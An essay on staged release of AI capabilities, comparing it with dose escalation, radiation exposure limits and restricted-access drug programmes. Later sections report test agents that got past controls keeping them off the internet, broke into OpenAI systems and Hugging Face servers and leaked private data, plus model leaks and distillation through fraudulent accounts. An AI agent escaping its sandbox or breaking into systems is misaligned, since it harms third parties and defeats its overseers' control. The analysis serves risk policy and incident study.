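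The choice of early users affects what they find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a staged release may not reveal every possible use, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. The board could include people a company might overlook. It would also reassure auditors that they won't lose access for publishing unflattering results.

To learn about misuse by the public, a developer would have to give some of the public access. It could choose 3,000 applicants by lottery, keep its safeguards on, and watch closely. Finding no misuse would then suggest a misuse rate below one in 1,000. This evidence would be weaker than in a drug trial, because criminals may behave well until they think nobody is watching. The lottery would therefore be better at detecting careless or impulsive misuse than at detecting a patient attacker.

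### GPT-2's four steps

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an unusually well-documented example of learning between steps. Anyone could download each version, so the dose was the strength of the model, not the number of users. OpenAI raised the dose by releasing larger models, meaning ones with more parameters, or weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Increase | What OpenAI published to help detect the model's text |
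|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.9 times | A stronger detector |

Each increase was proportionally smaller than the one before, much as the French committee had recommended for drugs.

OpenAI mainly feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the company monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but no evidence on public forums that anyone was misusing the model. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by the May release.

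This evidence was weakest for the most dangerous users. OpenAI divided potential attackers into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as those backed by governments. The well-resourced groups seldom discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by them. It expected the staged release to affect mainly the first two kinds of attacker.

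The lack of misuse in 2019 may also have reflected GPT-2's limits. The model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. That obstacle would disappear as models improved, so the clean record was weak evidence of what people would do with a stronger model.

Much of what OpenAI learned came from outside researchers with private access to the larger models. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain picked the most readable fake news stories from three sizes of GPT-2 and asked people whether they were credible. Stories from the 355-million-parameter model scored about 66%, and those from the two larger models scored about 75%, similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up that used stories not selected by hand, the gap between the two largest models was again smaller than the gap between the 355- and 774-million-parameter models. This was useful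 evidence that releasing the largest model would add little risk, and OpenAI could get it before the release.

OpenAI's own tests were less reassuring about detection. Its simple detector classified 88% of texts correctly when the smallest model had written the fakes, but only 74% when the largest had. The stronger detector classified about 95% correctly with the largest model, though other tests showed that an attacker could make detection harder by training GPT-2 further on a chosen kind of text.

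Meanwhile, other people were reproducing the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a version but decided not to publish it after discussions with researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Their account appeared in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest version. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because a motivated group could copy the results. By November, OpenAI's release decision had much less effect on the public's exposure than it had in February.

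### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI later made frequent releases of this kind a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that a laboratory cannot predict everything people will do with a model, so developers need to learn from real use while the stakes are still fairly low. It also argues that governments, companies and the public adapt more easily to a series of modest changes than to a single very large change.

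Some harms seem to require this approach. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Testers can measure whether a model writes a good school essay, but not how a country's teachers will respond once every pupil can use the model.

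However, a short interval between releases does not guarantee a small change in what the models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, whereas the newer GPT-6 Astra did so reliably. Experience with Sol's users could not have shown how people would misuse an ability that Sol lacked. The jump from Sol to Astra resembles the move from 20 to 50 mg in Rennes, except that AISI could find the difference through testing, without putting anyone at risk.

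Frequent releases may also speed up development. Each one brings in revenue and shows competitors what is possible, which can leave less time to study the next one. OpenAI could reply that holding models back would only make the eventual jump in capability larger. This is persuasive if development would continue at the same pace in private, but less so if releases are driving the pace.

Staged releases also differ from drug trials, where volunteers agree to take a risk and researchers watch them closely. If a hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack, its patients did not agree to that risk, and the developer may never learn that they were affected. This difference matters more for a hacking model than for a writing assistant, whose mistakes mostly affect its users.

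### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether a developer should take a step now or wait depends largely on how it will learn about the danger. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, assuming that development was permanent and that more information would arrive with time. They showed that a planner should then be more cautious than the average costs and benefits suggest, because waiting keeps both choices open. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

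A simple two-period example applies this to AI. A new capability has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. A full release is worth 10 per period if the capability is safe and −30 per period if it is dangerous. The developer may learn which it is before the second period, either simply by waiting or only if some people use the model.

| Plan for the first period | Total expected value if waiting reveals the danger | Total expected value if only use reveals it |
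|---|---|---|
| Release to nobody | 8 | 2 |
| Release to everyone, permanently | 4 | 4 |
| Release to a tenth of users, permanently | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Release to everyone, with the power to withdraw | 10 | 10 |

A permanent full release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in total. If waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer does better to wait and release it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If only use can reveal the danger, waiting only postpones the risk. The limited release is then much better than either waiting or a permanent full release, because it reveals the danger at a tenth of the risk of a full release. If the developer can withdraw the model and no lasting damage remains, a full release is best.

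The result changes if the possible loss per period is 300 instead of 30. Releasing the model permanently to a tenth of users then has an expected value of −3.2. A release to 1% of users would still be worth 6.9, but only if such a small group revealed the danger just as reliably. It might not, because the 3/n limit is higher for a smaller group. The group must be small enough to keep the damage tolerable and large enough to reveal the danger, and for some harms no group meets both conditions.

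Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) analyse a more realistic version of learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, many industries can adopt a new technology, and society learns about its risks over time. The best path of adoption is gradual and usually speeds up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress increases the potential harm and is a reason to adopt more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology at the wrong pace because they do not bear all of the damage.

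The accelerating path in the economic model seems to conflict with the French committee's advice to make smaller proportional increases at higher doses. In the model, information about the technology arrives as time passes, whereas in the Rennes trial a new danger appeared only above a certain dose, so success at lower doses did not justify a larger jump. Accelerating is therefore easier to defend when a developer adds more users of the same kind than when it makes its AI more capable.

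Gans (2025) reaches a different conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* because he considers learning that comes from real use. Delay then postpones the discovery of harm as well as the benefits, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while the damage can still be limited, so his argument for faster adoption is not a case for releasing everything at once.

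Regulators could require such experiments. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator decide whether a system can go straight to release or needs a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting for testing. After the trial, the regulator would allow a public release or have the system withdrawn. A tax on expected harm would not work as well, because the regulator cannot observe how risky developers believe their systems to be. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation.

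Most new capabilities involve learning both from use and from waiting. A developer can study a model's hacking skills in private but needs real users to learn how the public will behave, and some effects take months to appear however many users there are. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They assume that a technology's scale can never be reduced, and that the company may know more than the regulator but cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

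Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that goes more slowly than the cap probably has private reasons for caution, so the regulator need not push it. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however strongly it favours expansion.

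Applied to AI, this would mean a limit on how quickly access grows, in addition to any limit on its final level. The proof does not specify the maximum rate. A regulator would still have to estimate the observation lag and find a single measure of scale, even though users, tokens and strength can grow at different rates.

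## Harms with no safe dose

Limiting the speed of expansion is most useful when harm begins only above some level of exposure, because the developer then has a chance to notice it early and stop. Some harms may be threshold-free, meaning that their probability rises from the first unit of exposure. Every user then adds some risk, however slowly the developer admits them. The best-studied example is cancer from radiation.

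### The linear no-threshold model

A very large dose of radiation kills enough cells to burn the skin, but burns do not occur below a threshold dose. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the added chance of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

The usual American unit of radiation dose is the rem. US rules allow nuclear workers up to 5 rem a year. A common estimate is that each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. Under the model, 10 rem adds 0.5 points and 0.1 rem adds 0.005 points.

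Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an international assessment that the survivors' risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, or roughly 10 rem. At lower doses, the extra cancers are too few to detect, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. To detect a rise from 20% to 20.5%, researchers would need to compare about 100,000 people who had received 10 rem with 100,000 who had not. At 1 rem the rise is a tenth as large, and each group would need about 10 million people.

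The case for a straight line at low doses therefore rests partly on biology. There could be a threshold if cells repaired all the damage from small doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could never cause harm, but NRC staff judged this unlikely in 2012. Critics reply that cells repair DNA and adapt to small doses, so a line drawn from high doses may exaggerate the risk. Many scientists accept part of this criticism and use a gentler slope at low doses, but their line still reaches zero risk only at zero dose. Some critics argue that small doses are good for people. The NRC rejected petitions based on that claim in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence.

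Finding a threshold might not change much for workers. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

Because regulators know of no safe dose, they have long required operators to stay below a maximum and also to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model (LNT). The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed dropping it too, but kept LNT because it had found no suitable replacement. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the dose limits would stay the same and that operators would have to take stricter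 precautions as doses approached them. The NRC accepted comments until August 31, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, and expected to finish the rule within months.

The NRC criticizes ALARA for having no clear stopping point. Nuclear companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid the same dose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency is weakening protections even while confirming the science behind them. The two sides largely agree on the risk model but disagree about how much effort a very small risk deserves.

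### One chance in a million

The same reasoning applies to an AI capability that one person could use to cause a catastrophe, such as help with making a dangerous virus. Suppose each user has a small, independent chance p of doing so in a year. One person's access for one year is a user-year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in N user-years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table shows the results if p is one in a million.

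| User-years | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

At first, ten times as many user-years bring ten times the chance of at least one catastrophe, as in the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. That chance levels off as it approaches 100%, but the expected number of catastrophes keeps rising in proportion to user-years.

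This capability could easily pass a test based on the therapeutic index. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50% at about 693,000 user-years, so if 1,000 user-years gave half of the benefit, the index would be 693. Yet those 1,000 user-years carry a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or one per user-year. The capability would have to save more than one life per user-year to be worth releasing even to this small group.

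### When a threshold exists but nobody knows where

Before a release, an unknown threshold can look almost the same as no threshold. Suppose a company believes that harm begins at some number of users between zero and a million, with every number equally likely. If it admits 100,000 users, it has a 10% chance of passing the threshold. If the harm instead has no threshold and p is one in a million, the same number of users creates a 9.5% risk in the first year.

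The two risks diverge if the company then keeps the number of users at 100,000.

| Years at 100,000 users | Chance of harm so far, unknown threshold | Chance of harm so far, no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |

If there is a threshold and the first year passes safely, the company can stay at that level without further risk, provided the harm would have appeared by then and the threshold does not move. Staged release suits this kind of harm because each successful step establishes a level that is safe to keep. A harm with no threshold carries the same 9.5% risk every year, even if the company never admits anyone else.

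A quiet first year barely helps the company tell whether there is a threshold, because the probability of such a year is 90% with a threshold and 90.5% without one. Ten quiet years would be better evidence, since their probability is 90% with a threshold and 37% without one, but few companies could wait that long.

One practical way to judge whether a harm has a safe dose is to ask whether anything absorbs small amounts of it, as DNA repair might do for radiation. Security teams may be able to contain ten simultaneous attacks on a country's hospitals but not 500, so some of the harm from a hacking model could have a threshold. A contagious virus is different because one release can spread without further help from the attacker.

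Experts can also put a harm in the wrong category. Regulators have long treated radiation cataracts as an injury that occurs only above a threshold dose. The NRC notes that newer evidence points to a lower threshold than scientists once assumed, and that cataracts might instead occur by chance, as cancer does.

### What staging does by itself

Suppose a developer admits 100,000 users at the start of each year for ten years instead of admitting a million at once. The first group gets ten years of access, the second gets nine, and so on, which adds up to 5.5 million user-years instead of 10 million.

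| Over ten years | A million users at once | 100,000 more each year |
|---|---|---|
| User-years | 10 million | 5.5 million |
| Expected catastrophes if p is one in a million | 10 | 5.5 |
| Chance of at least one if p is one in a million | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| Chance of at least one if p is one in 100 million | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Staging cuts expected harm by 45%. If every user-year does the same amount of good, staging also cuts the benefit by 45%, so the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same. Both plans have a million users by the tenth year and carry the same annual risk from then on.

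If p never changes, gradual expansion is therefore hard to justify. The developer should admit everyone at once if an average user-year does more good than harm, and nobody otherwise. If the first users would do far more good than later ones, as 50 well-chosen organisations might with a hacking model, the developer should admit only those first users.

Staging does better if p falls over time, perhaps because safeguards improve. If p fell by 20% a year, the staged release would cut expected harm by 62% and would still cut the benefit by 45%.

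Screening out the riskiest people can achieve more. Suppose one user in 1,000 is dangerous and these users account for 90% of the risk. A check that turned away 90% of them and 5% of everyone else would cut expected harm by more than 80% and the benefit by only about 5%. Without such a check, a staged release could attract dangerous users first, since determined attackers have a strong reason to apply early.

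A developer can also improve the ratio by stopping in time, but this requires a warning before the first catastrophe, which failed attempts could provide. If there are 100 detectable failures for every catastrophe, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 30,000 user-years, during which the risk of catastrophe is about 3%. If there are only ten failures for every catastrophe, the same chance of a warning takes 300,000 user-years, and the risk of catastrophe over that period is 26%.

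The best argument for staged release when a harm has no safe dose is that nobody knows p, the chance of catastrophe per user-year, and early use provides evidence about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious weakness, which would make p one in 100,000, and a 90% chance that p is zero. The average is one in a million, but a million user-years carry a risk of about 10%, compared with 63% if p were certain to be one in a million. If 100,000 users cause no catastrophe in the first year, the chance that the weakness exists falls from 10% to about 4%. But the developer would have taken a 6% risk of catastrophe to learn this, so it should first look for the weakness in private tests.

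### Controlling who takes thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1956 as a sedative. By the time Germany and several other countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, about 10,000 children had been born with injuries from it, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Many had severely shortened limbs.

A single dose of thalidomide at the wrong time in pregnancy can injure a fetus, and the type of injury depends on the day. *Thalidomide—Then and Now* links exposure between 20 and 24 days after fertilisation to defects of the outer ear, and exposure between 24 and 30 days to limb defects. Starting with a small dose or releasing the drug slowly would not make it safe in pregnancy. Patients who cannot become pregnant do not face this risk at any dose, although men have to use condoms because the drug may pass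 into semen.

Doctors later found that thalidomide relieves a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for this use after trials in which skin improved in 70% to 80% of patients taking the drug, compared with about 25% of those on a placebo (FDA, 1998). The approval came with a programme called S.T.E.P.S., under which doctors, pharmacists and patients must register before they can prescribe, dispense or take the drug. Sexually active women who could become pregnant must use two methods of birth control, take a pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting, and repeat the test during treatment.

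The results were very good. According to *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006), about 124,000 patients had registered by the end of 2004, of whom about 6,000 could become pregnant. One became pregnant while taking the drug and had a miscarriage. Tests caught two other pregnancies before the women received the drug. Another 69 women had false positive results, so 96% of the positive tests were wrong. Those errors caused worry and probably some delays, but these harms were small compared with the severe birth defects the tests were meant to prevent.

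The programme's task was easier than its size suggests, because most patients were taking thalidomide for cancer and only 5% could become pregnant. One pregnancy among 6,000 women is also compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,300. Even so, Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) had reason to propose the programme as a model for other drugs with large benefits and serious risks.

### The mixed record of isotretinoin

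Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, is a harder test of the same approach because many of its patients are young women. Like thalidomide, it can cause severe birth defects at any dose. The FDA approved it in 1982, and the manufacturers tightened the precautions several times because too many pregnant women were still taking it. In 2005, the manufacturers and the FDA created a single national system called iPLEDGE.

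Before treatment, a patient who can become pregnant takes a pregnancy test, waits 30 days while using two forms of contraception or abstaining from sex, and takes a second test. The pharmacist then has seven days to dispense at most a 30-day supply, and can do so only after the system issues an authorisation. The patient repeats the test every month and has to answer questions about the risks.

A low failure rate can still cause a good deal of harm when there are many users. The manufacturers' own report, IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), gives a recent rate below one pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant. Over 16 years, the second test caught at least 516 pregnancies before the patient had taken any of the drug. But in the ten months to December 2021, another 184 patients had pregnancies that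 were or may have been exposed to it. A rate below one in 1,000 implies that there were more than 184,000 patients. Even if iPLEDGE had matched the thalidomide programme's rate of one in 6,000, a group that large would have had about 30 such pregnancies.

Other studies report higher rates. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* compares estimates from four countries.

| Country | Period | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users |
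|---|---|---|
| United States | 1997–2017 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Germany | Not given | 3.5 to 6.7 |
| Canada | 1996–2011 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| France | 1987–2011 | 0.32 to 0.95 |

Canada's programme was voluntary, yet its rate was similar to that of the United States, which makes strict control harder to justify. The manufacturers cite a much higher Canadian rate, 16 to 24 per 1,000. But *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, which describes the same Canadian study, gives a rate of 3.1 to 6.2 during treatment. The rate reached 24.9 only when the researchers extended follow-up to as long as 42 weeks.

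Researchers also disagree about whether iPLEDGE improved on the American programme before it. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce exposure. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a California study in which the risk fell significantly, with 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment. Strict control probably helps, but it is uncertain how much.

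The system has also failed by blocking treatment it was meant to allow. When it moved to a new website in December 2021, many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. The FDA acknowledges in *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* that this interrupted treatment for many patients. A month later, the problems were still not fully solved.

In February 2026 FDA approved looser rules. Doctors may now let patients take pregnancy tests at home once treatment has begun. The agency also removed a 19-day wait for patients who missed their first seven-day window. The manufacturers had called that wait essential, and it had caught 12 pregnancies in about five years. FDA decided that the drug's benefits would still outweigh its risks without the wait.

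Regulators do not always match the rules to the danger. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023) compared 11 American programmes for drugs that can harm a fetus. The programme for mycophenolate, a transplant drug with a moderate to high risk, contained only recommendations. For six of the ten drugs, nobody had enough data to say how large the risk was.

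### Vetting people who want help with biology

Like the thalidomide programme, vetted access to a model's biological capabilities controls who can use them rather than how soon. Anthropic's separate access programme for professional biologists works this way, though an AI company has a harder task than a pharmacist.

A pregnancy test is cheap and usually accurate, but no comparable test exists for bad intentions. A company can check that an applicant works at a university, but a dangerous applicant may work there too. Most isotretinoin patients want to avoid the harm as much as their doctors do, whereas an attacker will try to defeat the checks.

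The consequences of a failure differ even more. Each failure of iPLEDGE can harm one fetus, or occasionally twins, while one misuse of a biological capability could start an epidemic. Suppose a company gives 10,000 biologists access for a year and one in 1,000 is dangerous, roughly the failure rate that the isotretinoin manufacturers report. If each of those ten people had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year, the total risk would be about 1%. At the thalidomide programme's failure rate, it would be about 0.17%, which many people would still find far too high.

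The drug programmes do suggest two improvements. A patient can become pregnant during treatment, so doctors repeat the pregnancy test every month and pharmacists dispense only a month's supply. An AI company could similarly let access expire unless the biologist's employer confirms the project is continuing. The pharmacist is also a second check, independent of the doctor. Companies that make DNA to order could provide a similar check by screening what customers buy, so an attacker who fooled the AI company would still have to fool them.

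A company cannot learn p from any of these measures. The biological uplift trials of 2026 involved far too few people to measure a chance of one in a million. A clean record would not help either, because showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million user-years without a catastrophe. If p were exactly one in a million, that much use would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe.

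### Whether some capabilities should have no users at all

If a capability is unsafe with any number of users, one possible conclusion is that nobody should have it. Toh and Jain propose a scheme in which access narrows as systems become more dangerous and reaches zero at a maximum capability. Under their scheme, nobody should build or deploy a system above that maximum, even for vetted users. They take the maximum from the SAFE AI Operating Point framework, which sets it at the point where humans could no longer keep effective control.

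The opposing view is that a dose can be acceptable without being safe. When the NRC revised its limits for nuclear workers in 1991, it chose a limit at which a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would be roughly the same as the risk of death in other industries. The FDA's decision on the 19-day wait involved a similar judgement. By this reasoning, a society could decide how much risk of catastrophe it will tolerate each year and divide that by p to find how many people could have access. With a tolerance of one in 1,000 and p at one in a million, the answer is 1,000 people. If better safeguards cut p to one in 100 million, it rises to 100,000.

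This calculation shows that threshold-free harm from users cannot justify a ceiling by itself, because a small enough group of users will keep the harm within any tolerance above zero, however dangerous each user is. There are at least two good additional reasons for a ceiling.

The first is that a system may be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, because it might escape its developer's control or thieves might steal it. If r is that fixed annual risk, the total for N users is approximately

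r + pN

If r is one in 2,000, the same tolerance allows 500 users. If r is one in 500, the risk is too high even with no users, so the company should not build the system. This is close to Toh and Jain's position, since their ceiling concerns loss of control and applies to building as well as release.

The other reason is that the smallest useful group may be too large. If a capability does little good until 5,000 laboratories have it, but the tolerance allows only 1,000, no level of access is both useful and acceptable. The developer could still build the system to study it, but should not release it until p is at least five times lower.

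How strict the tolerance should be is a separate dispute. If the linear model holds, giving 20 million people an extra tenth of a rem would cause about 1,000 deaths from cancer. Allowing 1,000 user-years of a capability, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, would cause the same number on average. The two are equally bad if only the average matters, but the AI release will almost certainly kill nobody and might kill a million, and a society may struggle to recover from a loss that large. Nuclear workers also accept their risk in return for pay, while the victims of an engineered virus would have had no say. Both differences support a lower tolerance for catastrophes than for scattered deaths, though neither requires a tolerance of zero.

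The strongest practical case for a ceiling is that developers cannot measure p and have a financial reason to assume it is low. An estimate that is a hundred times too low would let in a hundred times too many users. A ban on a whole class of capability leaves less room for that error. But the ban also gives up every benefit of the capability, including its use in developing vaccines and other defences. It restrains only the developers who obey it, and Toh and Jain acknowledge that some will publish powerful models regardless. Stopping them would require enforcement across borders.

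## Leaks, published weights and other exposures that cannot be withdrawn

When a doctor stops a treatment, the body clears the drug. An AI developer can end some kinds of exposure even faster, by closing an account or switching off a model. Other kinds are permanent, because a developer cannot delete a file from a stranger's computer or make people forget what they have learned.

| What has got out | What the developer can still do | What remains |
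|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Close accounts or shut the model down | Answers that users have saved |
| Details of a software flaw | Help to fix the software | Every system whose owner has not installed the fix |
| A method of attack learned from a model | Warn defenders | The method |
| Answers used to train another model | Block further copying | The other model |
| The model's weights | Very little | The whole model, in every copy |

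A disclosed flaw at least becomes less dangerous as owners install the fix. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, only an eighth of the original number are still vulnerable after three months. The fix works like an antidote, in that attackers still know about the flaw but can do less harm with it.

### Permanent exposure and permanent harm

Stopping an exposure does not undo the harm it has caused. A woman who takes one thalidomide tablet early in pregnancy can stop at once, but any injury to the fetus is permanent. Conversely, people might keep a model forever but be able to repair most of the harm they do with it.

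| | Harm that people can repair | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure that the developer can stop | A criminal uses a hosted model to take a shop's website offline for a day | A criminal uses a hosted model to steal and publish medical records |
| Permanent exposure | Someone uses a downloaded copy of GPT-2 to write spam | Someone uses a downloaded model to help make a contagious virus |

The ability to withdraw a model is most useful when early harms are small or repairable. If the first incident is a catastrophe, withdrawing the model can only prevent further ones. A permanent release may be acceptable if the worst likely result is spam.

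### The whole model behind every limit

A slow-release tablet becomes less dangerous as it empties. Twelve hours after a dose, the theophylline tablet in the earlier example has only about a sixth of its drug left to release all at once. With a hosted model, the full capability is behind the access limit from the first day, so a leak could expose all of it whether the company has admitted 50 organisations or 50,000.

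Each new organisation also brings staff and suppliers who might give outsiders access. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Admitting fewer organisations makes a leak less likely, but it does not make the leaked model less capable.

A small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access in late April. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

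This was a tiny overdose in terms of user numbers, since it added one small group to the roughly 50 organisations with access. But Glasswing relied on vetting, so if the group had the same version as Anthropic's partners, the group's own restraint probably did more to prevent harm than any remaining limit.

The leak could have been much worse. The group had access to a model on a server, and Anthropic could cut off that access once it found how the group got in. If the group had stolen the weights, it would have had a permanent copy that it could share with anyone.

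Later evidence is mildly reassuring. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But the report covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so other misuse of these models may have gone undetected.

### Harm before any release

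In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems before it had any outside users. The model was a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing its hacking skills by running many copies as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Looking mainly for answers to the test, the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

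The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
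| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The observation lag, from the first break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert, was eight days, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. It could have been shorter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was.

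OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the model could do. Fried reports that the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into computer systems fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that the missing safeguards made a large difference.

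This creates a problem for any test that counts exposure from the day of release. Workers in a drug factory can inhale a powerful drug before any patient takes it, and a dangerous model can likewise do its first harm on the developer's own computers. In the earlier formula r + pN, this danger is part of r, the risk that exists even with no users. The developer should count the copies it runs itself as exposure, especially when their safeguards are off.

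OpenAI was able to stop this exposure. It quarantined the prototype's weights, paused some training and tightened its controls. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule could have reduced days of uncontrolled activity to less than an hour, but only if an alert had sounded when the activity began.

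Hugging Face could repair some of the harm too, for example by replacing stolen passwords and keys. But once private data has been in a public dataset, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone, because anyone might have copied it.

### Losing a model one answer at a time

Distillation is a slower kind of leak that happens through access the developer provides. A company sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own weaker model to imitate them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this method is legitimate and common. AI companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use fake accounts to copy a competitor's model.

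Copied answers accumulate in a competitor's collection because nothing removes them, so even a slow leak can eventually add up to a large loss. Repeated doses of a drug, by contrast, reach a steady state as the body clears them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the model, about 670 each. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 860 each.

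A rate limit would have forced Alibaba to use more accounts. To keep up 3 million exchanges a day, it would have needed the following numbers of accounts.

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| 860 exchanges | About 3,500 |
| 300 exchanges | 10,000 |
| 100 exchanges | 30,000 |
| 20 exchanges | 150,000 |

With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account and only 3,500 accounts, collecting 151 million exchanges would have taken about 14 months instead of three. That delay would be useful, but the February campaigns had already involved 24,000 accounts, so 30,000 might be achievable. A limit of 20 would hinder copying much more, but it would also interrupt honest programmers whose coding tools send many requests.

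Anthropic has had more success by reducing what a copier can learn from each exchange. It restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model produces before its final answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. At those rates, copiers making the same effort would need between 2.5 and 25 years to collect what they previously collected in three months.

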